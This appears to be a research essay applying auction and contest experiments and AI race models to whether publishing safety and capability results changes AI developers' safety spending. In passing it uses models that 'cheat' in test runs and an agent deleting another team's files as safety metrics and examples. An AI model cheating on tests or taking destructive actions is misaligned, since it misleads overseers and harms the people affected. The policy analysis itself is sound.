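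It also can't separate anticipated regret from reaction to earlier losses, because students under loser feedback saw the winning bid after every auction they lost and responded to it. Among students who had lost with the same value and the same bid, those who had missed 40 units of profit raised their next bid by about 6 units more than those who had missed none. Students who had lost with a high bid tended to bid less the next time. This could reflect regret at having paid, but chance alone would produce some of this pattern, as in the Bari experiment. Hyndman and colleagues report no separate test of the first auction, where students had no earlier losses to react to. That test would be the most useful one to see, given the failed replications in first-price auctions.

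### Bidding more than was worthwhile

The students in Maryland left with an average of $20.36, including the $20 fee. If everyone had followed the risk-neutral equilibrium, they would have made about $3.33 on top of the fee instead of 36 cents. Loser feedback reduced the average profit by about 4 units per auction for men and 6 for women, and the women who received it lost money on average.

Many students would have done better by bidding nothing. Hyndman and colleagues calculated the most profitable response to how the other students actually bid. Under outcome-only feedback, anyone with a value below about 27 should have bid zero. That threshold rose to about 43 under loser feedback because the competition was tougher. Students who wanted to make money should therefore have dropped out more often when they could see the winning bids, but students actually dropped out half as often.

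This may not worry someone who wants developers to spend more on safety. Overbidding in an auction only transfers money from the bidders to the auctioneer, but safety spending can also benefit the public, even when the developer would have been better off keeping the money. Whether the overspending lasts matters more, since a company's accountants and shareholders may notice that it isn't paying off. In the last five auctions, revenue was down to 42.03 under outcome-only feedback but was still 59.90 under loser feedback. The gap had grown, so the effect didn't disappear as bidders gained experience over the 20 rounds.

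### When luck decides, or everyone gets a share

In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins even if she bids only a cent more than her rival. Competition between AI developers is rarely so clear-cut. A company with a slightly worse model may still win a big customer by luck, or it may keep a slightly smaller share of the market.

Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton (2013), in *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games*, compared two kinds of contest. They put 123 students at the University of Nottingham into groups of three, which stayed together for 60 rounds. In each round, every student received 1,000 points and could spend any of them competing for a prize of 1,000 points. Some groups played a lottery, in which a student who accounted for a third of her group's spending had a one-in-three chance of winning the whole prize. In the other groups, such a student got a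 third of the prize. Risk-neutral equilibrium spending is the same in both contests, about 222 points per student or 667 per group.

Half of the groups in each contest learned only their own results, and the other half also learned what their rivals had spent and earned. The table shows average spending per group in the last 30 rounds.

| Contest | Equilibrium | Own results only | Rivals' spending and earnings as well |
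|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prize | 667 | 657 | 794 |
| Lottery | 667 | 1,110 | 752 |

Feedback about rivals raised spending by about a fifth when the prize was shared and lowered spending by about a third when the prize went to one person by lottery. Both differences are statistically significant.

The increase probably comes partly from imitation. Suppose three students spend 300, 200 and 200 points on a shared prize. The first gets 429 points and the others get 286 each, so she makes a profit of 129 while they make 86 each. Students who can see her results may copy her. If both of the others do, each student spends 300, receives 333 and makes only 33. As long as a group spends less than the prize is worth, the biggest spender makes the most profit, so imitation keeps pushing spending up. Fallucchi and colleagues found signs of this in how students changed their spending from round to round,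 although students moved more strongly towards the most profitable response to their rivals' last choices.

In the lottery, a student who learned only her own results couldn't work out what the others were spending, so she couldn't tell whether she had lost because she spent too little or because she was unlucky. Spending in these groups stayed high for all 60 rounds. In the last 30 rounds, the three students together spent more than the prize was worth in 59% of contests, and 70% of students earned less than they would have by spending nothing. Students who got feedback about their rivals could see that the competition was excessive, and many cut back.

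Feedback doesn't always reduce spending in a lottery. In *Facing Your Opponents*, Mago, Samak and Sheremeta (2016) found that telling contestants about one another's spending didn't change total spending. Their groups of four played for 20 rounds, and the moderating effect may take longer than that to appear. Fallucchi and colleagues point out that the difference in their own lottery wasn't statistically significant after 20 rounds either.

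Loser's regret is probably weaker in these contests than in an auction. After the all-pay auction, B can say that $46 would have won, but someone who loses a lottery can't say that about any amount, because a bit more money would only have improved her odds. When the prize is shared, nobody loses outright. The contests differ in decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small lead determines who wins. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2023) compares kinds of contest using a standard formula, in which a player who spends s against a rival's t has a winning chance of sʳ/(sʳ + tʳ). If B spends $31 against A's $45, her chance is 41% when r = 1, which is the lottery. It is 13% when r = 5, and it approaches zero as r grows without limit, which gives the all-pay auction.

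The two experiments differed in more than the type of contest, so they don't establish that feedback raises spending in decisive contests and lowers it in lotteries. The students in Maryland met a new opponent each time and learned only the winning bid when they lost. Those in Nottingham faced the same two rivals for an hour and saw everything the rivals spent and earned. Any of these differences could have contributed to the opposite results.

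Fallucchi and colleagues also ran a version of the lottery in which each student could choose between public spending, which her rivals would see, and private spending, which they wouldn't. Both cost the same and counted equally towards winning. Students made only 32% of their spending public in the first half and 13% in the second. Feedback about rivals reduced spending in the other lottery groups, but here total spending ended up about as high as in the groups that never learned anything about their rivals. A voluntary disclosure rule might fail in the same way, because developers could choose not to disclose their results.

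### Does disclosure keep weak competitors in?

A developer that decides it can't win on safety might stop investing in it. This is worse than a bidder dropping out of an auction, because the developer will probably keep releasing models. If the greatest danger comes from the least careful developer, a disclosure rule that raises average safety investment could still do harm by discouraging that developer.

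The Maryland experiment gives some reassurance, since loser feedback made students with low values less likely to bid zero. Hyndman and colleagues suggest that people drop out to avoid regretting having paid, but that when they might learn the winning bid was affordable, they also worry about regretting staying out. Müller and Schotter (2010), in *Workaholics and dropouts in optimal organizations*, studied contests in which participants differed in ability. In theory, effort should rise smoothly with ability, but participants with low ability gave up and those with high ability tried too hard. Müller and Schotter attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. According to Hyndman and colleagues, fewer participants gave up in a version that told them the ability of whoever had made the most effort. However, that version also changed how participants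 were matched and what choices they had, so feedback may not be the reason.

Feedback about rivals also reduced the differences between competitors in the other experiments. Mago and colleagues found that contestants' spending became more similar even though the total didn't change. In the Nottingham lottery, the average gap between the highest and lowest spender in a group was 628 points when students saw only their own results and 403 when they saw their rivals' too. In the second half, fewer students spent almost nothing and fewer spent almost everything. This would be useful in AI safety, where raising the lowest investments may help more than lowering the highest by the same amount hurts.

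None of these experiments shows what happens when a competitor learns that she is persistently weaker than her rivals. In Maryland, each student got a new value and a new opponent every round, so losing to a bid of 70 revealed almost nothing about her chances next time. In Nottingham, the groups stayed together, but all three students had the same budget and the same prize. A developer that comes last in three successive rounds of published tests has more reason to be discouraged, because it will face the same companies again and they may still have more money, more researchers and better methods.

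Theory suggests that knowing how much a rival values the prize can drive the weaker side out. In the all-pay auctions that Betto and Thomas study, each of two players knows from the start how much the prize is worth to the other. Being predictable would put either player at a disadvantage, so both choose their spending at random within some range. In one worked example, the weaker player spends nothing with probability 1 − ω₂/ω₁, where ω₁ and ω₂ are the prize's values to the stronger and the weaker player. If the prize is worth half as much to the weaker player, she spends nothing half the time. Total spending falls as the stronger player's value rises, because the weaker player takes part less often.

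Betto and Thomas use the same example to study winner's regret, which a disclosure rule could create by showing the winner how far ahead she was. Winner's regret makes both players spend less on average but doesn't change the weaker player's chance of staying out. With values of 0.4 and 0.2 in their formulas, average spending falls by only about half a percent, though it falls more when the prize is worth more to the weaker player. More generally, full disclosure, unlike loser feedback, gives the leader a reason to save money. A developer whose model cheats in 0.8% of runs may see that a rival's model cheats in 8.0% and decide that 3% would have been good enough.

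Disclosure could therefore lead a weak developer to try harder if it sees that a winning score was within reach, or to give up if it sees the same rivals far ahead year after year. Many of the students in Maryland apparently responded in the first way. The experiments were not designed to detect the second response, so the halving of zero bids in Maryland is weak evidence that disclosure would keep a trailing developer investing in safety.

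The students also could compete only by spending more on what decided the winner, whereas an AI developer can compete by moving money from safety to capability as well.

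## Are developers competing on safety or on capability?

A developer that loses to a rival has reason to regret not having spent more on whatever made the rival win. That regret should increase investment in safety if the rival won because its model was safer, but could reduce it if the rival won because its model was more capable. The effect therefore depends on whether customers, insurers and governments reward safety or capability.

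### One budget and three ways to win

In a made-up example, two developers, Ash and Birch, each have $100 million to divide between safety and capability. Both want a contract that is worth $80 million to Ash. Neither knows what the contract is worth to the other, only that every amount between $0 and $100 million is equally likely. Either safety or capability decides who wins the contract, and money spent on the deciding one brings only a better chance of winning. Money spent on the other earns back exactly what it cost, through ordinary sales if it went to capability or avoided accidents if it went to safety.

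Every million dollars that Ash spends on trying to win is therefore a million it can't spend elsewhere, whether or not it wins. That makes the contest an all-pay auction, so the formulas from Hyndman and colleagues' model apply unchanged. The table shows how much Ash would spend on safety, in millions of dollars, if regret at having paid and loser's regret both have a weight of 1, as before.

| Who gets the contract | No regret | Regret, winning level hidden | Regret, winning level revealed |
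|---|---|---|---|
| The safest developer | 32.0 | 26.7 | 44.3 |
| The most capable developer | 68.0 | 73.3 | 55.7 |
| Every developer above a safety threshold that costs $40 million to reach | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

Revealing the winning level raises Ash's safety spending by almost $18 million if the contract goes to the safest developer. If the contract goes to the most capable developer, the same disclosure leads Ash to move that amount from safety to capability, even though Ash's feelings and budget are the same in both cases.

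When capability decides the contract, Ash needs the winning rival's capability result to work out how narrowly it lost. The rival's safety score is enough only if Ash also knows the rival's total budget.

With a threshold, Ash and Birch can both win, so neither can narrowly lose to the other. Ash might still narrowly miss the threshold and wish it had spent more, but it would learn that from its own score, so publishing Birch's score would make no difference. The threshold also gives Ash no reason to spend more than 40 million on safety.

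Most customers probably care about both safety and capability. Suppose they give safety a weight of 0.3 and capability a weight of 0.7, and a million dollars raises Ash's safety score by three points or its capability score by one. Moving a million from capability to safety then adds 0.9 to Ash's overall score and takes away 0.7. Loser's regret would raise safety spending here even though customers care more than twice as much about capability. It is most likely to have this effect on a developer that has neglected safety and can still improve it cheaply. For example, a model that cheats in 8.0% of test runs has far more room to improve than one that cheats in 0.8%.

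The fixed budget also matters, because with more money from investors, Ash could respond to losing on capability without cutting safety. But more money can't recover two weeks spent on testing, so a capability race can still reduce the part of safety investment that consists of delay.

The sizes of the effects in the table depend on the assumption that a loser regrets a missed profit only if it learns the winning level, which the Prague experiments give reason to doubt. The signs depend only on which kind of spending wins, because loser's regret, if it has any effect, favours spending on whatever decides the prize.

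### What the safest developer learns from full disclosure

The winner learns the size of its lead under full disclosure but not under loser feedback. Suppose the contract goes to the safest developer and is worth $50 million to Birch. Under loser feedback, Ash spends $44.3 million on safety and Birch spends $15.1 million. If someone then published both figures, Ash would learn that it could have won with just over $15.1 million and put the other $29 million into capability.

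If Ash knows in advance that it will see Birch's figure, it may spend less to avoid this winner's regret. When winner's regret is added to the all-pay auction equation, also with a weight of 1, the three regrets cancel exactly, and Ash spends $32 million on safety, as it would without regret. With half that weight on winner's regret, it spends about $37 million. Both amounts exceed the $26.7 million Ash would spend if the results stayed hidden, but full disclosure at equal weights loses about 70% of the increase in spending that loser feedback would have produced.

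The loss may be smaller in practice. Winner feedback had little effect on the students in New York and Prague, although it lowered bids in some of the repeated auctions. When capability decides the contract, the same regret helps safety, because a developer that learns it is much further ahead on capability than it needs to be can move some of the money back to safety.

### How well AI evaluations fit the auction

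Loser's regret can raise safety investment only under four conditions, which an auction meets almost by definition. AI evaluations meet some of them.

- **There is a visible prize.** A developer can rarely see what a rival's better safety score earned, if it earned anything.
- **The scores are comparable.** Gray Swan runs the same tests on each new release, so its scores meet this condition reasonably well. Scores from different sources often don't. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, the insurance adviser Joerg Proeve points out that a model's hallucination rate, meaning how often it makes things up, changes with the test set, the evaluator, the model version and the business using it.
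- **The developer can choose to raise its score.** More money for training, safeguards and monitoring can probably improve most safety scores, though the developer can't be sure in advance how much improvement its money will buy.
- **The winning level was worth its cost.** A developer knows its own costs, so it may be able to estimate what matching a rival's score would have cost. It will find it much harder to say what matching the score would have earned.

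The scores are therefore the strongest part of the analogy, and the prize is the weakest. A regulator could supply one.

### An auction in which safety is the bid

Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose an all-pay auction in which each developer's bid is the money it spends on making its model comply with safety rules. Their design combines a threshold with a prize for doing better than a rival:

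1. The regulator announces a minimum compliance score, a deadline, a release date and an extra reward. The cost of just reaching the minimum score is the threshold price.
2. Each developer decides how much to spend on compliance and submits its model. It can't recover the money, whatever happens next.
3. The regulator tests the models, rejects those below the minimum and allows the others onto the market.
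4. The regulator pairs the approved models at random. In each pair, the developer of the more compliant model receives the reward, called a premium, which might be a tax credit or faster approval.

Random pairing gives about half of the approved developers a premium. A developer that could never have the safest model might still be paired with a weaker opponent, so it has less reason to give up than in an ordinary all-pay auction.

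Without the premium, no developer would spend more than the threshold price, because the extra money would earn nothing. But if there is a premium and everyone spends exactly the threshold price, any developer could beat whichever rival it met by spending a dollar more. Others would do the same, and spending would rise until a slightly better chance of the premium was no longer worth the cost.

For a developer that values the premium at v, this gives a best bid of

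b = p + ∫₀ᵛ z f(z) dz,

where p is the threshold price and f describes how common each premium value is among its rivals. The integral is the ordinary all-pay bid for the premium. If premium values were equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, it would be v²/2, the same as the equilibrium bid without regret in the previous section.

For example, suppose the threshold price is $50 million. The combined value of release and the premium to each developer is equally likely to be any amount up to $100 million, and the premium's share of that total is equally likely to be anything from zero to a half. A developer that values release at $60 million and the premium at $30 million should spend about $61.9 million. It then has an 81% chance of the premium and makes an average profit of about $22.4 million. Under a plain threshold, it would spend $50 million and make $10 million. The premium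 raises the developer's safety spending by almost $12 million and still leaves it better off.

### Where the 20% and 15% come from

Bornstein and colleagues report that their auction raises spending on compliance by about 20% and participation by about 15%, compared with a plain threshold. They calculated both figures from the model's formulas, using two assumed distributions of values, and no company took part. They also simulated 100,000 auctions and found that a simulated developer loses by departing from its best bid. These simulations test the model's algebra rather than how real developers would behave.

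In the numerical case above, about 31% of developers could expect a profit from submitting a model under a plain threshold, compared with about 39% under the auction. The difference comes from developers that would lose money on release alone but can expect the premium to make up for it.

For spending, they averaged the best bid over developers and compared it with the threshold price. They describe the gain as "upwards of 20%", but it varies a lot with the threshold. When every total value is equally likely, the gain reaches 20% only if the threshold is fairly low: average spending under the formula is about 19% above a threshold price of $25 million, 12% above one of $50 million and 10% above one of $75 million.

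The calculation also counts as rivals some developers that would stay out. With a threshold price of $50 million, a developer that valued release at $40 million and the premium at $20 million would lose about $4.5 million on average even with its best bid, so it wouldn't submit a model. The formula for f still includes it because it values release and the premium together at more than $50 million. Correcting this would change the percentages, but not the conclusion that a premium gives developers a reason to exceed the threshold.

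### What loser feedback would add

In this auction, a developer gets outcome-only feedback, meaning it learns only whether it won the premium. Bornstein and colleagues don't discuss publishing the bids. In their model, developers care only about money, so publishing the bids after a single auction would change nothing.

If developers do feel loser's regret, telling each loser how compliant the winning model was could raise spending further. Suppose the premium is equally likely to be worth anything between $0 and $50 million to each developer. A developer that values it at $40 million would spend $16 million above the threshold price if it felt no regret. With the two regrets from the Ash and Birch example, it would spend about $13.3 million above the threshold if the regulator hid the winner's compliance level and $22.2 million if the regulator revealed it. All of that increase would go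 to safety, because safety decides who gets the premium.

Random pairing might weaken the effect. A developer that met the safest model in the auction could blame the draw instead of its budget, especially if it learned that it would have beaten everyone else. Bornstein and colleagues also offer a version without luck, in which a developer's share of the premium equals the share of approved models it matches or beats. A developer in the middle would get about half. That seems fairer, but nobody would narrowly lose the whole premium, so developers would have less to regret.

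### Who would judge safety, and who would pay for it?

*UMD Research Sends AI Safety to Market*, an account of the project by the researchers' own university, the University of Maryland, describes the bid as the money a company has spent on meeting safety benchmarks. Spending is a poor measure of safety if developers differ in skill. A developer with better methods might spend $20 million to reach a score that costs its rival $40 million.

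The proposed regulator would avoid the crudest form of this mistake by comparing the models' compliance scores rather than the companies' accounts. But the mathematics still depends on two assumptions, that every developer faces the same costs and that a higher score always costs more. To support the second assumption, Bornstein and colleagues trained an image classifier to identify people's gender from photographs and varied how much of the training data came from a racial minority. As that share rose from 5% to 50%, a measure of unfairness between racial groups fell from 22.55 to 9.38. Collecting more data costs money, so in this case better compliance did cost more. But making an image classifier fairer is very different from preventing an agent from deleting another team's files.

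A developer could also spend its money on passing the regulator's tests without making its model safer. Bornstein and colleagues leave the design of the tests to future work. They suggest that developers could give the regulator access to their models, with audits and the threat of legal action to keep the developers honest. Until the tests are good, a larger premium would also give developers more reason to game them.

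The premium could also be expensive. Bornstein and colleagues suggest that releasing a new Gemini model might be worth $3 billion to Google, so a $10,000 tax credit, one of their examples of a premium, would hardly affect Google's safety budget. In their model, the premium makes up a quarter of a developer's total value on average, which would mean $1 billion on top of a $3 billion release. They don't say who would pay this to half of the approved developers. Offering faster approval instead would cost the government less, but it is valuable only if other developers have to wait.

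The model also treats the value of releasing a product as fixed. If money for safety comes out of the capability budget, as it does for Ash, each extra million spent on compliance could make the product less attractive to customers. The premium would then have to make up for those lost sales too, so how large it needs to be depends on what the market already pays for safety.

### Do customers pay more for safer models?

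The market for capability is easier to measure. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices for AI models with a scale of capability built from 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year. Posted prices rose slightly, and the whole decline came from new models that were more capable than the ones they competed with at similar prices. A developer whose model stops improving will soon be charging as much as its rivals for a less capable model. Zhu's index leaves out private discounts and doesn't measure safety.

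Some evidence suggests that more expensive models are safer. *Lumen-bench* (2026) tests, in several languages, how often models that can operate software tools take harmful actions. The most expensive group of models had the lowest median rate, but the rate didn't fall steadily as prices rose, and models in the same price group differed widely. One model that cost $0.24 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) took harmful actions in 0.56% of cases, while another that cost $3.25 did so in 1.22%. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that customers were paying for safety, since expensive models also tend to be more capable.

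Consumers place some value on privacy, a quality related to safety. In June 2026, Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to choose between hypothetical subscriptions. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to stop human reviewers from reading their conversations and $2.97 to keep the conversations out of training data. But only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, and price was the main reason for 38% of the choices in the experiment. People who say they would pay for safety might also be slow to do so.

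Trust doesn't seem to win a developer much of the market either. Among people who ranked both assistants, 59% trusted Anthropic's Claude more than OpenAI's ChatGPT, but ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users and Claude for 7%. This suggests that a developer can lose on trust and still win most of the customers. Trust may still help, since Claude might have had even fewer users if people had trusted it less.

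Customers also can't reward a difference they don't know about. About 60% of the people Zou surveyed didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, although more than 80% were concerned about how companies used their data. Those who did know had adopted more privacy protections, even after Zou controlled for how concerned they were. Publishing safety results might similarly strengthen the reward for safety by informing customers, but Zou's finding is a correlation from one survey, and people who look up a policy may already be more careful.

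### Do insurers and governments?

Insurers could reward safety more directly by charging less to cover a safer model. The start-up AIUC is trying this. According to Fortune (2025), it audits AI agents by trying to make them fail, leak data or act dangerously, and bases insurance prices on the results. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, became the first company to obtain such a policy, after a certification process that simulated more than 5,000 attacks and failures.

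The market for dedicated AI liability insurance is still tiny, and Proeve calls its total premium "immaterial". Most technology companies that buy ordinary cover with an AI clause pay according to their revenue, staff numbers, industry and past claims, with no test of how their models behave. He also quotes a June 2026 report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded that current AI evaluations aren't fit for setting insurance prices. A benchmark may show how often a model fails in a controlled test, but an insurer needs to know how often the model will cause losses in use and how large they will be.

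According to Proeve, most insurers have decided for now that AI liability can't be insured, and they are narrowing their existing policies and adding exclusions for AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policies to help the United States build a stronger market for AI insurance. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds that insurers offer specific cover for some problems, such as hallucinations and declining accuracy, but that failures of widely used models are especially hard to insure. One such failure could lead to claims from many customers at once. Insurers are therefore least able to price the largest risks faced by developers of the most advanced models.

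Even a thriving insurance market might not produce much loser's regret. If Ash's premium depends only on Ash's own audit, Ash won't lose its discount if Birch scores higher. Insurance would reward each improvement in safety, which a threshold doesn't, but the developers wouldn't be competing for that reward. Publishing Birch's score would matter only if customers or insurers used it to judge Ash.

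Evidence about governments as customers is harder to find, and there seems to be no published comparison of what they pay for safer and less safe models. Voters appear to want safety. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment with 14,239 respondents, adding a safety objective to a proposed AI rule made people about 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose it. But respondents gave up nothing by choosing a rule. The regulatory auction would need a government to turn that support into a payment, and according to the University of Maryland account, someone would first have to create the regulator and agree on how to measure safety.

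On present evidence, developers seem to compete mostly on capability, though some buyers also ask for a minimum level of safety. Safety may still decide some contracts, especially when the competing models are similarly capable. But a developer that has just lost customers to a rival would usually have more reason to study the rival's capability results than its safety results, and to wonder how much it could have gained by moving faster.

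## Does knowing how close a rival is make developers cut safety?

Even without regret, a rival's capability results could change a developer's safety spending by showing how close the race is. Several models of AI races assume that developers must trade safety against speed. In the best-known model, publishing capabilities can make a disaster more likely, though later work suggests this depends on how much luck affects the race.

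### A race the best performer always wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety level, so being careful slows it down. The team with the best performance always wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level, which is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

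A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the team's enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that Ash and Birch, the two developers from the previous section, are now in this race. Ash has a capability of 0.9, Birch has 0.8, both know this, and e is 0.5. If Ash chose a safety level of 0.5, its performance would be 0.4. Birch could beat that with a safety level just below 0.4. Winning would then be worth almost 0.4 to Birch, compared with 0.25, half of Ash's safety level, if it let Ash win. Birch would therefore undercut Ash, which would give Ash a reason to cut its own safety level.

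The cutting stops when Birch can no longer gain from it. Call the capability gap Δ and Ash's safety level s. Birch can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it, while letting Ash win is worth (1 − e)s. Birch lets Ash win if

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

Ash wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

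With a gap of 0.1, Ash's safety level is 0.2, and the probability of a disaster is 80%. To win, Birch would have to set its own safety level below 0.1, which would be no better for Birch than letting Ash win. If Birch's capability were only 0.5, the gap would be 0.4, Ash's safety level would be 0.8, and the probability of a disaster would be 20%. With a gap of 0.5 or more, Ash could be completely safe and still win.

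Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the leading team. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, the average gap between two teams is µ/3. As long as µ is no larger than e, the average risk is therefore 1 − µ/(3e), which matches their result.

The probabilities are not forecasts. They are high partly because full safety costs a whole unit of performance, more than Ash's entire capability.

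### What Ash would do without knowing about Birch

If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. A stronger team is more careful because it expects to win anyway. Ash would choose a safety level of 0.6.

Finding out about Birch could therefore raise or lower Ash's safety level. Ash would cut its safety level from 0.6 to 0.2 if it learned that Birch was at 0.8, but would raise that level from 0.6 to 0.8 if it learned that Birch was at 0.5. The effect changes direction at a gap of 0.3.

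The overall effect of publishing capabilities depends on how often races are close. The table gives the average probability of a disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. In the "unknown" column, teams don't even know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this resembled AI research at the time, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard it would be to build the technology.

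| Largest possible capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Publishing capabilities makes a disaster less likely on average in the first row, which has the same enmity as the Ash and Birch example. It makes no difference in the second row and makes a disaster more likely in the other two. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low. The claim in their abstract, that danger increases the more teams know about their own and one another's capabilities, is therefore too simple.

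When µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners, and all the risks are lower. But the risk falls faster when capabilities are private, because then only weak teams cut safety. A weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut safety if their capabilities are close. With µ at 10 and e at 1, the risk is 1.3% if capabilities are private and 9.7% if they are public.

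### How luck changes the answer

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. It covers states building dangerous military technology, including AI. A competitor whose performance is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

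The effect of luck is easiest to see when two developers know that they are equally capable. Suppose both have a safety level of s, and one of them cuts it by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the cut gains it mεes/4. The cost is that its AI is now more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which loses it ε/2. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

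s = 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1.

The table shows the results for an enmity of 0.9.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Safety level of two equally capable developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.22 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 |
| No luck | 100% | 0.00 |

When luck plays no part, two equally capable developers take no precautions, because the slightest lead wins everything. At a decisiveness of 2, they take full precautions, because a small lead isn't worth even a small risk of disaster.

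Publishing capabilities still has two opposing effects. Developers who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut safety to get ahead. Luck mostly weakens the second effect. When capabilities are public, much of the danger comes from close races, where developers quickly become more careful once a small lead no longer guarantees victory. Much of the danger under private capabilities comes from weaker developers, who cut safety because they think they may be behind, and luck changes their behaviour more slowly.

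In their main numerical example, with µ at 1.44 and e at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the two effects balance at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Publishing capabilities is safer than keeping them private in less decisive races and more dangerous in more decisive ones. But for the same µ and e, the formulas for a race without luck give a risk of about 49.5% whether capabilities are published or private. Publication therefore adds the most risk in this example when the race is highly decisive but luck still plays some part.

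Competitors that know no one's capability, including their own, are always at least as safe as those that know only their own. This has little practical use, because no disclosure rule can keep a developer from knowing the results of its own tests.

### How decisive is the AI race?

No one seems to have estimated m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race becomes more decisive as progress becomes more predictable, and give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and it was spending heavily to build one first.

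On this reasoning, publishing capability results is safest early in a technology's development. Emery-Xu and colleagues cited experts who thought that transformative AI was still decades away. Developers that expect it within a few years, and think they know how to build it, have more reason to cut safety when they learn that a rival is close. On the other hand, a market is less decisive than a race for a single prize if the second-best developer keeps many of its customers.

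In their summary of the work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI laboratories regularly published capability results and still invested significantly in safety. They see this as evidence against the original model's prediction and attribute it to the uncertainty of research. The laboratories' behavior suggests that public knowledge of capabilities doesn't always lead developers to cut safety, but they might also have invested in safety to satisfy customers, regulators or their own staff.

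The historical evidence is mixed too. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated how many long-range missiles they had, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly to catch up. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented some of that buildup, but it had the opposite effect in the space race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that the Soviet Union was ahead in a race the Americans had not been hurrying to win, and the first American satellite followed four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues use these cases to illustrate their model, but a few chosen examples can't test it. In the missile race, the United States was also responding to false claims, not just secrecy.

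A wide gap isn't always safe either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state isn't very capable, that state doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. But if the rivals are very hostile, the shared risk can fall when the weaker state catches up. So publishing results that show a wide gap might make a hostile laggard more dangerous.

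### When the loser can cause a disaster too

The original model counts only the winner's safety level, which may be reasonable if the first powerful AI ends the race. But several developers can have dangerous models in use at once, so Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety level count for up to half of the total.

Because a developer's precautions now matter even if it loses, less capable developers take more care when enmity isn't too high. But there is also a moral hazard, meaning that each developer takes too little care because others bear part of the consequences. In the original model, a developer's own safety level fully determines how safe its victory is. If the loser's safety level counts for half, only half of a developer's precautions protect its own victory, and the other half protect its rival's.

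If developers are hostile, the return to being careful falls sharply as the loser's share of responsibility for safety grows. When no developer knows its own capability, this return is proportional to g + (1 − g)(1 − e), where g is the winner's share of responsibility and e is the enmity between developers. With an enmity of 0.9, the expression falls from 1 when only the winner counts to 0.55 when both count equally. Developers would then cut their safety levels by up to 45%, unless they were already at the maximum. In simulations with public capabilities, Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that the risk rises as the loser's share grows.

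In their summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that if losers can also cause a disaster, policymakers should pay more attention to the most capable developers and give them reasons not to neglect safety. They suggest sharing safety knowledge with the leader, which would make precautions easier without revealing how close the race is. Their focus on the leader differs from the usual worry, which is that a weak developer will cut corners to catch up.

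### More competitors

The number of developers may matter as much as what they know about one another. In the original model with public capabilities, when µ and e are both 1, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk of disaster from 67% to 83%. With more teams, the leader is more likely to have a close rival.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at or above human level. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed, and catastrophe becomes more likely.

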